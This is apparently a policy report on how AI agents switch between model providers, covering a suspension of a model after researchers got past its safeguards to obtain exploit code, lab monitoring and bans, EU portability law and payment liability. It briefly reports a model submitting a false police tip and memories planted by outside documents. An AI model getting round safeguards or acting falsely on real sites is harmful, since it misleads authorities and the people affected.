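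The order still allowed Americans to use the models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even a lab that has a customer's payment details may not know basic facts about who is using its model, such as their nationality.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought the order was an overreaction because its tests showed that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes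 Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to customers worldwide again the next day.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops some harmless coding work. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. An agent set to use Fable 5 may therefore complete some steps on Opus 4.8, and an operator who records only the model named in the settings will log the wrong model for those steps.

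### Where the agents went in June

Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, runs AI agents for its customers. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, Spiro (2026) writes that the company automatically moved every agent using Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 with no downtime, although the post is also an advertisement for Cosmic. When Fable 5 returned, the agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless customers switched them back. A 19-day withdrawal could therefore change an agent's model permanently without its owner deciding to change it.

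In *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a developer describes making the same switch by hand, but claims to have used Fable 5 for six days when it had been available for only three. In both accounts, the work stayed with Anthropic, which could still monitor the requests.

The short release also limited the disruption, as the research and advisory firm Gartner points out in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*. Gartner advised companies to choose a replacement model according to the risk of each task rather than rely on a vendor's automatic fallback, and to pause any work that could not tolerate a change in safety behaviour. That advice is sensible because the rate of successful attacks on OpenClaw agents varied widely between models in Wei and colleagues' tests.

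There is less evidence that the order pushed agents to other labs. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. But that ranking covered the week the order arrived, so much of the demand must have predated the order. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites spending data from Ramp, a company that tracks its business customers' purchases. Among customers buying AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open-source and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. The order may have contributed, but these models were also much cheaper.

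### The April rule on outside harnesses

The best account of an agent leaving Anthropic's models involves a price change. On 4 April, Claude subscriptions stopped covering use through outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw. Subscribers could still run OpenClaw on Claude but had to pay for it separately. A customer posted Anthropic's e-mail about the change to a developer forum, under the title *Tell HN*.

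The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent working all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's standard rates, while the subscriber might be paying $200 a month. Anthropic said it had limited capacity and was giving priority to customers using its own products and API.

Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own harness and then locking out open source. He had joined OpenAI in February, so the rule also hurt a project with links to a competitor. The cost gap is enough to explain the decision, though it does not rule out a competitive motive.

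Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* describes how one affected subscriber, an analyst at the research firm, relied on an OpenClaw assistant named Kyoshi for exercise coaching, family obligations and work. Running Kyoshi on Claude under the new rule would have cost $25 to $50 a day. The analyst used OpenRouter to redirect Kyoshi's requests to Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, which cut the cost by a factor of about 20.

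Kyoshi kept its name and its history with the analyst. The analyst remained an Anthropic customer for serious coding, but Anthropic no longer handled Kyoshi's requests. The analyst compared prices and hardware but did not describe testing whether Kyoshi was as safe on Kimi. That test would have been worth doing for a personal assistant that reads e-mail and reorganises files.

The rule did not last. In May, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for subscribers to use with outside harnesses, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). It paused that plan on 15 June, and Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that outside apps were then drawing on ordinary subscription limits. An operator who moved an agent in April to save money might have had no financial reason to do so by summer.

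### A lab's four powers

A lab can set rules for using its model, monitor the traffic it receives, ban accounts and withdraw the model. These measures apply to the lab's own service, but the operator usually keeps the agent's memory, persona and credentials.

| Power | What it can achieve | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | Make some uses forbidden or expensive | The operator can choose a lab with different rules |
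| Monitoring | Detect and block harmful requests | The lab cannot see work done on another company's model |
| Account bans | Cut off one customer | The operator can open another account or use another lab |
| Withdrawal | Cut off every customer of a model the lab hosts | Harmless users lose access too, and agents can switch models |

Rules about harnesses are hard to enforce when one harness can imitate another. In January, Anthropic strengthened its defences against outside software that posed as Claude Code. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that Anthropic's abuse filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and that the company was reversing those bans. Even a brief mistaken ban could harm someone whose agent handles urgent work.

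Monitoring can reveal connections between accounts that look separate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a group of accounts that the company attributes to the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The accounts had identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges. An operator running one agent on one account would not leave such an obvious pattern.

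A lab can look back only as far as its stored data allows. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Its Claude Code documentation also describes a Zero Data Retention option for some organisations. That option protects confidential work, but it could leave an investigator dependent on the operator's logs.

A lab can learn more if it also supplies the harness. In July, Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reported that a researcher found a hidden channel in Claude Code that encoded where a user's traffic was going. That information could help a lab spot disguised accounts, but collecting it secretly gives customers a reason to choose another harness, where the lab would see less.

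A lab can be slow to notice a problem even when it has good access to evidence of what an agent did. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's testing and internal use. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic was both the model provider and the operator, so it had far better access to the evidence than it would have for an agent running on a customer's machine.

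Banning an account stops the agent from using that lab's model, but the lab can no longer see what the agent does next. A harness such as Hermes Agent may then switch to a backup model. The lab could instead leave the account open, block the harmful requests and collect evidence, but this is hard to justify if the agent might hurt someone in the meantime. To stop more of the agent's activity, the lab would need help from the companies that issued the agent's credentials, such as its bank or e-mail provider.

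Withdrawal is the strongest and least precise of these powers. Anthropic objected that the June order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. Many of those people presumably had nothing to do with cybersecurity, and an attacker could have switched to another model as easily as Cosmic moved its customers' agents.

Somebody also has to bear the cost of work that stops during a withdrawal. Gartner says most business contracts for AI did not anticipate a sudden government suspension, and recommends checking their clauses on model availability and events outside the vendor's control. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises companies to find out which models their software suppliers use and whether those suppliers have tested a fallback. Otherwise, a company may not learn that it depends on a model until a supplier's product fails.

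### Open-weight models as a destination

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. A lab cannot withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Gordon explains that running such a model on one's own computers avoids control by both its developer and governments.

Operators lose less capability by making this move than they once did. In June, Gordon reported DeepSeek's own estimate that its V4 model was three to six months behind the most advanced models. The move can also save money. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), compared with $50 for Fable 5.

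An open-weight model still needs a computer to run on. Kyoshi's owner considered running a model at home, but the best graphics card in the house had only 24 gigabytes of memory, and the Apple computers that might have been able to run one were on back order for about five months. Using Kimi through OpenRouter was easier.

That choice still allowed OpenRouter, or whichever company was running the model, to refuse the analyst's requests. These companies would have some of a lab's powers, although they did not train the model and may know less about its weaknesses. An investigator should therefore ask who hosted the model as well as who made it. Operators can remove every outside company from that part of the agent only by running the model on their own hardware.

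Only a minority of businesses do this so far. Ramp's 6.1% figure includes hosted access to open-source models as well as models that companies run themselves. People with confidential work and people who expect a lab to ban them are among those with the strongest reason to run a model privately, and the two groups can look the same from the outside.

### What labs share about misuse

If one lab bans an operator for harassment, the next lab the operator signs up with may not know about the ban. Labs could address this by sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

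After the June withdrawal, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. In the draft, a jailbreak's score depends on how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to let officials test its new safeguards.

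This work mainly concerns methods of attack. It would help a second lab recognise a jailbreak that the first had seen, but it does not give labs a shared list of banned customers. MJ Rathbun's persona file contained no jailbreak, so a scoring system like this would not have applied to it.

A shared list would face legal obstacles because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Labs can warn each other about a new technique with relatively little risk if each decides independently how to respond. But if they agreed to refuse the same customer, that customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott, especially if one lab had a commercial reason to exclude it. The April dispute shows why that suspicion could arise, since the restricted harness had ties to a rival.

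Privacy law limits what an abuse report can contain. Account records include names and payment details, and an agent's conversations often describe people who never dealt with the lab. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a lab needs a legal basis for passing on personal data and may share only what the purpose requires. Preventing fraud can be a valid reason, but it would rarely justify sending a competitor someone's full history.

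If labs had automatically copied one another's bans in January, customers whom Anthropic had banned by mistake could also have lost access to other labs' models. It would be safer for labs to share a specific warning, such as a payment card linked to fraud, along with the evidence and a way to correct errors. The receiving lab could then watch the account more closely before deciding whether to ban it. Even this would miss an operator who used new payment details or ran a model at home.

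### The case for splitting an agent between suppliers

FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, argues that spreading an agent across several companies protects users, although in this report it has looked like a problem so far. A vertically integrated agent's model, harness and connected services all come from the same company. That company can gather a detailed picture of someone's life from their messages, photos, purchases and medical records, and use it to sell advertising or steer them towards its own products.

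FitzGerald compares this with Google's conduct in online search, where it was fined €2.4 billion for demoting rival shopping services. An agent could do the same less visibly, because it often gives one recommendation instead of a page of results. Users also find it harder to leave an agent as it learns more about them. OpenClaw avoids some of this difficulty by storing memory in local files.

The June withdrawal supports the argument about dependence. Customers lost Fable 5 because of a dispute they had no part in, and those who could easily change models were better off. *Open platforms beat power plays* argues that the US government and Anthropic had both shown they could restrict access, and that this was speeding up efforts by businesses and countries to secure AI that nobody else could cut off.

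The privacy argument is only partly convincing. FitzGerald suggests rotating between labs so that none has a complete record of the user's activity. But a model needs context to be useful, so a user who rotates between three labs may send all three the same long-term memory file, which summarizes their health, family and work, even though each lab sees only a third of the conversations. To get the full benefit, the user would have to limit which memories each model receives or, as FitzGerald also proposes, keep sensitive tasks on a local model.

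FitzGerald accepts that modular agents are harder to secure and leave users with more of the responsibility. Attackers have used malicious add-ons to steal data from OpenClaw users. An integrated provider can fix a weakness across its whole product, while the owner of a modular agent may have to notice the problem and update several parts. A skilled developer might accept that responsibility, but many people who just want help with their calendar would not know they had taken it on.

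The operator who benefits from privacy may not be the person the agent harms. When an operator spreads an agent's work across several labs to keep their own life private, a stranger whom the agent defames has to look for evidence in more places. Requiring every agent to use one company's model would be a poor solution, because that company could still miss the harm, and everyone else would lose the freedom to leave. It would be better for operators to release the relevant part of their model logs when someone has a credible complaint. No lab would need to see a whole log, but an operator who wanted to avoid blame could still delete the log.

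## European data portability law and responsibility after a transfer

An operator who runs OpenClaw can leave a model provider at any time because the agent's memory is on the operator's machine. Someone whose assistant keeps its memory on a company's servers needs that company's cooperation, which European law partly requires. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people take personal data from one service to another since 2018. The Digital Markets Act and the Data Act add rights against the largest platforms and against cloud providers. Legislators drafted all three laws before AI agents were common, so it is often unclear how much of an agent they cover.

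### What Article 20 requires

Article 20 lets people obtain a copy of the personal data about themselves that they have "provided" to a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and pass it to another controller. The right applies only if the controller processes the data by automated means and relies on the person's consent or a contract with them. It does not cover memories kept on another legal ground, such as the controller's own legitimate interests. The right also belongs to individuals, so the bookkeeping firm in the earlier example could not use it to move its agent.

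The *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016, revised April 2017) are the main interpretation of that right. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU privacy regulators, wrote them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the group, endorsed them at its first meeting.

The company must supply the data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format". Where an industry has no usual format, the regulators recommend open ones such as JSON or CSV, with enough metadata to make the data reusable. They doubt that PDF copies of an e-mail inbox would qualify. By that standard, a downloadable chat archive is a better response than a list of memories that an assistant writes on request. The metadata could include where each memory came from, if the company already records it. But a company may not process extra metadata just because somebody might one day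 ask to move, so Article 20 does not justify starting to record where memories came from.

The company normally has a month to respond, or up to three in complex cases, and can rarely charge a fee. It must send the data directly to another company where this is "technically feasible". Regulators take this to mean that the two systems can communicate securely and the receiving system can accept the data. Neither company has to build a compatible system, but the sender must explain any technical obstacle. Two AI companies can therefore avoid direct transfers for years by never building a connection. In March 2026, the Data Transfer Initiative described direct transfer under Article 20 as still a work in progress, with few exceptions.

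### What the sender and the receiver answer for

Under the guidelines, the sender acts on the user's behalf. It has to check that the request comes from the user, send the data securely to the right destination, and take steps to confirm that this is the data the user wants to move. It is not responsible for what the receiver does later, because the user chose the receiver.

Under the GDPR, the company that receives the data becomes a controller in its own right. It must explain what it will use the data for before the transfer, keep only what its service needs, and follow the rest of the regulation. It can also refuse the data. A user who downloads a copy is responsible for keeping it safe, though the old company should warn them of the risk.

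The old company has no specific duty to check the quality of the data before sending it. If a stranger's document has planted a false memory in an assistant, the old company can export that memory without breaching Article 20. It may still have breached the GDPR's separate requirement to keep personal data accurate, which also applies to the new company once it stores the memory. Exporting data does not delete the original, so each company can be responsible for its own copy of the false memory.

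This arrangement only partly matches Reed and colleagues' test of knowledge and control. The old company may know which document the assistant was reading, but it has no duty to investigate before the memory is transferred.

Under the guidelines, a receiver should delete imported data that it does not need, which fits Claude's practice of extracting selected entries. The sender does not have to keep data longer than usual in case someone asks for it. Both companies could therefore follow the guidelines and still discard the text that would show where an error began.

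### Data about other people

Most personal records mention someone else. The Article 29 Working Party did not want this to prevent people from using their right to data portability. In its view, a phone company should include the people a customer called in the records it provides, and an e-mail service should provide the whole contact directory. The same reasoning would let a user transfer a conversation with an AI assistant about their sister.

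The main restriction is on the receiving provider, which may process the sister's details only while they stay under the user's sole control and serve purely personal or household needs. It may not use them for marketing or to profile her. The regulators also recommend tools that let users leave out other people's data, much as CDT's Selective Memory lets them remove sensitive conversations.

Training a model on imported chats would be hard to reconcile with this restriction, because the company would be using the sister's information for its own purposes. Google's terms allow such training, although Google excluded European users when it launched its import tools. A company could try to remove details about other people before training, but that might leave little of a conversation about a family argument.

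The restriction also fits agents poorly because they can use the same memory for household and other purposes. Remembering the birthday of a user's sister serves a household need, but using that memory to e-mail her employer does not, even if the user considers the task personal.

### Four entries in one memory

A woman in France wants to change assistants. The table shows how Article 20 probably applies to four entries in her current assistant's memory.

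| Entry | Example | Does the right cover it? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact she typed | "I work as a nurse in Lyon" | Yes | Whether it covers the assistant's paraphrase as well as her message |
| Observed habit | She usually writes after 11 pm | The usage log is covered, according to the regulators | Whether observed data is something she "provided" |
| Inferred trait | "The user has diabetes" | No, according to the regulators | Whether showing her the inference changes its status |
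| Persona instruction | "You are Theo. Never flatter me" | Probably, if she wrote it | Whether it is personal data about her |

A fact the user typed is the easiest case, though the company might hold both her message and the assistant's version of it, because assistants write most memories unprompted, as Zannettou found with ChatGPT. A paraphrase that adds nothing is hard to call an inference. Whether it counts as one would matter if the company had deleted the original conversation and kept only the memory.

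Lawyers disagree more about the habit. The Article 29 Working Party counts search histories, activity logs and even heart rates from a fitness tracker as data a person provides by using a service. The European Commission thought this went too far and wrote to the Working Party, according to 7wData's *European Commission, experts uneasy over WP29 data portability interpretation*. The Working Party's view remains the official guidance. Even under that view, the right to data portability covers the times of her messages but not a conclusion the company draws from them, such as that she sleeps badly.

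Suppose the diabetes entry is wrong because the woman's mother had the condition, not her. The regulators exclude inferred data from the portability right, including profiles that a company creates to personalise its service. But the woman can still use her separate rights to see the entry and have it corrected. Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that saved memories are usually kept in searchable storage, much like a customer database, so rights of access, correction and deletion are easier to apply to them than to a model's weights. California's privacy law also treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information.

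The Data Transfer Initiative's *Digging in on personal AI portability* would instead exclude from portability derived data that a company keeps for internal use and never shows the user. It would generally include a model's replies, because the user helped to create them with their prompts. An inference displayed on a memory settings page has features of both, since the company derived it but shows it to the user. The essay also warns that a company could use proprietary methods to process everything it observes, delete the raw data and claim that nothing portable remains. A company whose assistant kept memories but not conversations would come close to doing that.

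Moving the inference can change its legal status. The first company could withhold the diabetes entry because it was inferred, but if she pastes the old assistant's list into Claude, she has provided that entry to Anthropic. The regulators likewise treat data that arrives through a portability request as data the user provided, so the portability right can cover it the next time she moves. The entry may then be transferred and treated as fact without anyone having checked it.

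The answer for the persona instruction depends on its content and author. "Never flatter me" expresses her preference, while a page about Theo's imaginary childhood at sea may reveal nothing about her. If she uses a character that a stranger published on Character.AI, she did not provide its description, and the stranger may own the copyright. If an agent can edit its own persona file, as MJ Rathbun could, the company might need a dated edit history to determine which lines she wrote.

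The guidelines do not cover personas. In its 2025 principles, the Data Transfer Initiative proposes that portability include personal data used to customise an AI service's actions, but not training data or model weights. The proposal would cover most of what people want to take with them, but the organisation acknowledged in a September 2026 essay that such data is harder to define than a chat history.

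### Who should control an inferred memory

Excluding inferences from data portability protects a company's investment in producing them but leaves the person they describe without a reusable copy. In *Beyond Provenance*, Chen, Qin and Lin (2026) use an economic model to ask who should control a memory containing such inferences. They assume that copying the memory costs almost nothing, but that keeping it accurate requires the person to correct it as their life changes and the platform to maintain the software that extracts and updates it.

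Suppose a person and a platform share the income from an AI agent's memory, and the person receives a fraction *s* while the platform receives 1 − *s*. If the person makes a correction that adds €10 of value, they do all the work but receive only €10 × *s*. The platform likewise receives only part of the value its own work adds. No split gives both of them the full return, because *s* and 1 − *s* cannot both equal 1. If either one owns the memory outright, the other has no financial reason to keep it accurate.

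The model also gives a reason to limit portability. A person risks exposure each time someone uses their memory, so wider use can discourage them from keeping it up to date. Chen and colleagues find that portability increases access to memories now but reduces the supply of good ones later. They still conclude that the ability to move a memory matters more than who nominally owns it. These results come from theory and a simulated economy. A woman correcting her medical details may care much more about good advice than about income.

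### Continuous access under the Digital Markets Act

Article 20 gives someone a copy of their data as it stands when the company answers the request. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) goes further for gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the European Commission designates. The Commission explains that Article 6(9) requires gatekeepers to give users, and any third party they authorise, free, continuous and real-time access to the users' data. This includes data that users generate by using the platform as well as data they provide, which avoids much of the dispute over observed habits.

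If an AI assistant came under this rule, its user could connect a competing assistant and keep both up to date. A correction to the diabetes entry could reach the second assistant immediately, but so could a memory that an attacker planted in the first. The second assistant's provider would need to check new entries continually, and the user would need an easy way to end the connection.

As of early December 2026, no AI assistant had a data portability duty under the Digital Markets Act. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, lists seven gatekeepers and 23 designated services, including Google Search, WhatsApp and Windows, but not ChatGPT, Claude or the Gemini app. The Commission decided that the Act did not need amending, but said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as "virtual assistants", a category already in the Act.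 It may also update the obligations that apply to AI.

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announces ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine. The Digital Services Act does not impose the obligations in Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act. The designation might help someone argue that ChatGPT also fits the Digital Markets Act's search engine category, but the Commission would have to decide that separately.

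The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants the Commission to designate the dominant assistants immediately. The ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out that the Act cannot cover a stand-alone AI service, however important, unless it fits an existing category. Scholars disagree about whether reading those categories broadly would be enough or legislators would have to amend the Act. An assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks on request seems to fit the ordinary meaning of "virtual assistant", but a bare model that developers rent through an API is harder to fit into that category.

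The Act already helps people bring data to an agent. A user can authorise an outside company to receive their Google Search history or Amazon purchase history. According to the Commission, more than 40 companies, mostly small or medium-sized, have adopted the new portability tools. The Commission also monitors AI features inside designated services, so a memory created by an AI feature in Google Search might have stronger protection than the same memory in the separate Gemini app.

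Gatekeepers generally need consent to combine personal data from a designated service with data from their other services, which limits how they can fill their own assistants' memories. In draft guidelines, the European Commission and EDPB (2025) add that the consent request must state the specific purpose. The European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final version, which will also cover portability, in the last quarter of that year.

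### Whether cloud-switching rules reach hosted agents

The bookkeeping firm cannot use Article 20, but it may be able to rely on the EU's Data Act. The Act contains rules on switching between cloud services, as well as rules giving people access to data from connected products such as cars. Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* notes that the switching rules apply to cloud providers of every size.

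The Act defines a data processing service broadly, as one that gives customers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources. This can include software that a provider runs for its customers. An agent platform that a company hosts and sells to many businesses probably qualifies, although the Act does not mention agents by name and it depends on how the service works.

If the rules do apply, the firm can take its exportable data and digital assets to another provider. Those should include the documents it uploaded, the persona file it wrote and the agent's output. The firm has a stronger claim to memories the agent created from its work than it would under Article 20, because the Data Act covers data that a customer's use of the service helps to generate. The provider can keep its trade secrets and intellectual property, which would usually include the model and may include parts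 of the harness. The firm could therefore take all of its agent's memories and still have to rebuild the software that uses them.

An operator that runs OpenClaw on its own machine gains much less, since it already holds these files. If it instead rents a machine from a cloud company, the switching rules can help it move the files and software to another host, but they do not make the agent behave the same way there.

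On 8 December 2026, the European Commission added Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure to the list of gatekeeper services, as it announced in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. It found that proprietary features made it difficult for businesses to leave, and gave the companies six months to comply with their additional duties. The designations apply to the cloud services, so an assistant does not become a gatekeeper service just because it runs on Amazon's or Microsoft's computers.

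### Why export rights were not enough

Article 20 requires the old company to release data but does not require the new one to accept it. After eight years, people can download a lot of data from online services but still have few ways to send it directly to a competitor. This suggests that the right alone has led few people to switch, though slow progress on transfer tools is only indirect evidence of what users did. Some may have downloaded their data and moved without a direct transfer, and others may not have wanted to leave.

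AI could remove one obstacle to transfers, the traditional need for software that translates one company's data format into another's. The Data Transfer Initiative suggests that an AI service may be able to interpret almost any format. That would make importing easier, but it would not establish whether the receiver is trustworthy.

Under the guidelines, the sender is not responsible for the receiver's later conduct, but a careless receiver could still expose the private conversations of the sender's customers and damage the sender's reputation. The sender also cannot demand whatever proof it likes, because the Article 29 Working Party treats excessive accreditation requirements as an unlawful obstacle. Otherwise, a large company could use security checks to keep out competitors.

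The Data Transfer Initiative set up its Data Trust Registry to give companies a neutral way to vet data recipients, so that a small business does not have to satisfy each large platform separately. Businesses apply to join, and the registry gives those it accepts a trust level and lists them publicly. The initiative cites Helmit, a German start-up that makes online child-safety tools. Helmit has Trust Level 2, the highest, and displays the registry's badge on its website.

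The organisation's principles for AI transfers call for the two companies to vet each other, but they do not list every test behind a Level 2 rating. A platform relying on the badge would need to know what the registry had verified and what the applicant had only described.

A rating also applies to the company, not to the memories it receives or the agent that will use them. A hobbyist's home agent is unlikely to have a rating. Its owner can download the data and load it into the agent without any company's approval.

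### Responsibility for data and for actions

A company can handle a memory lawfully and still supply an agent that does harm with it. Suppose the old provider sends a user's memories securely, and the new one explains what it will use them for, keeps only what it needs and protects the data. Both have met their duties under Article 20. If the agent then misreads an accurate memory and sends the user's rent to the wrong person, the portability rules do not determine whether the operator, the harness developer or the model provider should have prevented the payment.

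The GDPR lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules. Someone could use this if a company's failure to correct false personal data led an agent to refuse them a service. They would have to show that there was a breach and that it caused their loss, and know which organisation controlled the data. An agent can also do harm without breaching any data rule, for example by deleting a customer's files, and a business that loses money this way may have no personal data at stake.

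## Open banking and phone number porting as models

Data portability law does not settle who repays someone when an agent sends their money to the wrong person. Open banking, which lets customers authorise an outside company to read their bank account or start payments from it, raises a similar problem, and European payment law sets in advance who covers the loss if a payment goes wrong. American phone rules let people keep their number when they change carrier. This requires a shared record of which carrier serves each number, as well as checks on each transfer, because criminals have learned to steal numbers by moving them.

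### How an outside company starts a payment

The law in force is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), usually called PSD2. When a customer pays an electricity bill through a budgeting app, the company behind the app sends the payment order to her bank, and the bank moves the money. The company may not hold her money or change the amount or the recipient, and it must identify itself to the bank with every order. The bank cannot require a contract with the company first.

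The company needs a licence from a national regulator, which only a legal entity established in the EU can get. It has to submit a security policy, a three-year budget forecast and evidence that its directors are of good repute, and it must hold at least €50,000 in capital. The licence is valid throughout the EU. Each country publishes a register of licensed companies, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) combines these in a free online register. National registers must include any withdrawal of a licence.

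PSD2 also requires the company to have professional indemnity insurance, or a comparable guarantee, because €50,000 would cover little of the loss if a security breach hit thousands of customers. The insurance or guarantee must cover what the company could owe for unauthorised, faulty or late payments, and the minimum amount depends partly on the value of the payments it starts. The company stays fully liable for what its contractors do, so it could not send a harmed customer to an AI supplier for compensation instead.

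The customer normally has to prove who she is with at least two independent factors, which can be something she knows (a password), something she has (her phone), or something she is (her fingerprint). For an online payment, the check must also be linked to the exact amount and recipient, so an approval for €80 to the electricity company should not authorize a €500 payment to somebody else.

### Who bears a €500 loss

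An intruder breaks into the budgeting company's systems on Monday and sends €500 from the customer's account to a stranger. The customer notices on Tuesday and tells her bank. Under the refund rule, which the European Banking Authority reproduces in *Article 73*, the bank must refund the €500 by the end of Wednesday, even though another company was at fault. The bank can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the national authority.

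The bank then asks the budgeting company for the €500. The company has to prove that the payment was properly authenticated, accurately recorded and free of any technical fault in the part of the process it controlled. It cannot prove this after a break-in like this one, so it must repay the bank immediately. It can claim on its insurance, and the insurer bears the loss apart from any excess in the policy. If the company has collapsed and the insurance does not pay, the bank bears the loss and the customer keeps her refund.

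Other causes lead to a different final split:

| Cause of the €500 loss | Customer bears | Bank bears | Budgeting company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder in the company's systems | €0 | €0 | €500, less any insurance payout |
| Fault in the bank's own systems | €0 | €500 | €0 |
| Stolen phone, where she could have noticed the theft before the payment | Up to €50 | At least €450 | €0 |
| Stolen phone that she had already reported | €0 | €500 | €0 |
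| Her own gross negligence in protecting her login details | €500 | €0 | €0 |

If the bank claims she was grossly negligent, it must provide evidence. A record that somebody used her app is not necessarily enough. Her main obligation after the theft is to report it without undue delay, and within 13 months at most. The guaranteed refund covers only the payment, so whether she can recover a late fee on a bill she could not pay would depend on her contract and national law.

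The customer never has to find out whose systems failed. The bank and the budgeting company have the technical records, and they settle the question between themselves after she has her money.

### What the replacement would change

EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 to replace PSD2 with two laws. A directive would mainly cover licensing and supervision, while a regulation would cover users' rights, authentication and open banking (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The directive would also repeal PSD2 (European Parliament, *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations*, 2026).

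Parliament's economic committee backed the regulation by 50 votes to 2 in May (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted both texts on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. But as of 2 November, Parliament still had to vote at second reading and neither text was law (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so PSD2's liability rules should remain in use until at least autumn 2028.

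The agreed text, published as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the order of payment in the €500 example but changes what the bank has to prove. Under PSD2, the bank must show that a disputed payment was authenticated, meaning it passed the security checks. The new text requires the bank to show that the payer authorised the payment, and passing the checks may not be enough to prove that. An agent that holds its owner's passwords could pass every check while making a payment the owner never agreed to, so this change would help some owners.

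The new text also extends refunds to some payments that the customer approved. If a fraudster poses as a consumer's bank and tricks the consumer into paying, the bank must generally refund the payment once the consumer reports the fraud to the bank and the police. The bookkeeping firm whose agent paid a false supplier would not qualify, because the firm is not a consumer and the fraudster posed as a supplier.

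### The unsettled American rule

The United States has no equivalent chain of refunds for open banking. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to their financial data. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement this right. The rule would have required banks to share account data, including the details needed to start a payment, free of charge with companies their customers authorised.

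Banking groups sued in federal court in Kentucky on the day the CFPB announced the rule. In 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB first asked the court to strike down its own rule and then decided to rewrite it. That October, the court blocked enforcement during the rewrite. The largest banks had been due to comply by April 2026.

Even the 2024 version would have required less of outside companies than PSD2 does. They would have had to promise to limit their use of the data and to renew the customer's permission every year, but they would not have needed a special licence or insurance. The CFPB also left it largely to existing law and private contracts to decide how losses were divided.

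Existing US law protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but more slowly. A bank generally has ten business days to investigate and can take longer if it provisionally credits the account. A customer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. Reporting later can raise that limit to $500 or more.

These protections may not require a bank to refund an agent's mistakes if the customer gave the agent their login. If a customer gives another person their card or code, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. The wording refers to a person, so a court would have to decide how it applies to software.

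### How a phone number moves

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required American phone companies to let customers keep their numbers, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the first detailed rules that year. Mobile carriers in the 100 largest metropolitan areas had to comply by 24 November 2003, and those elsewhere by 24 May 2004.

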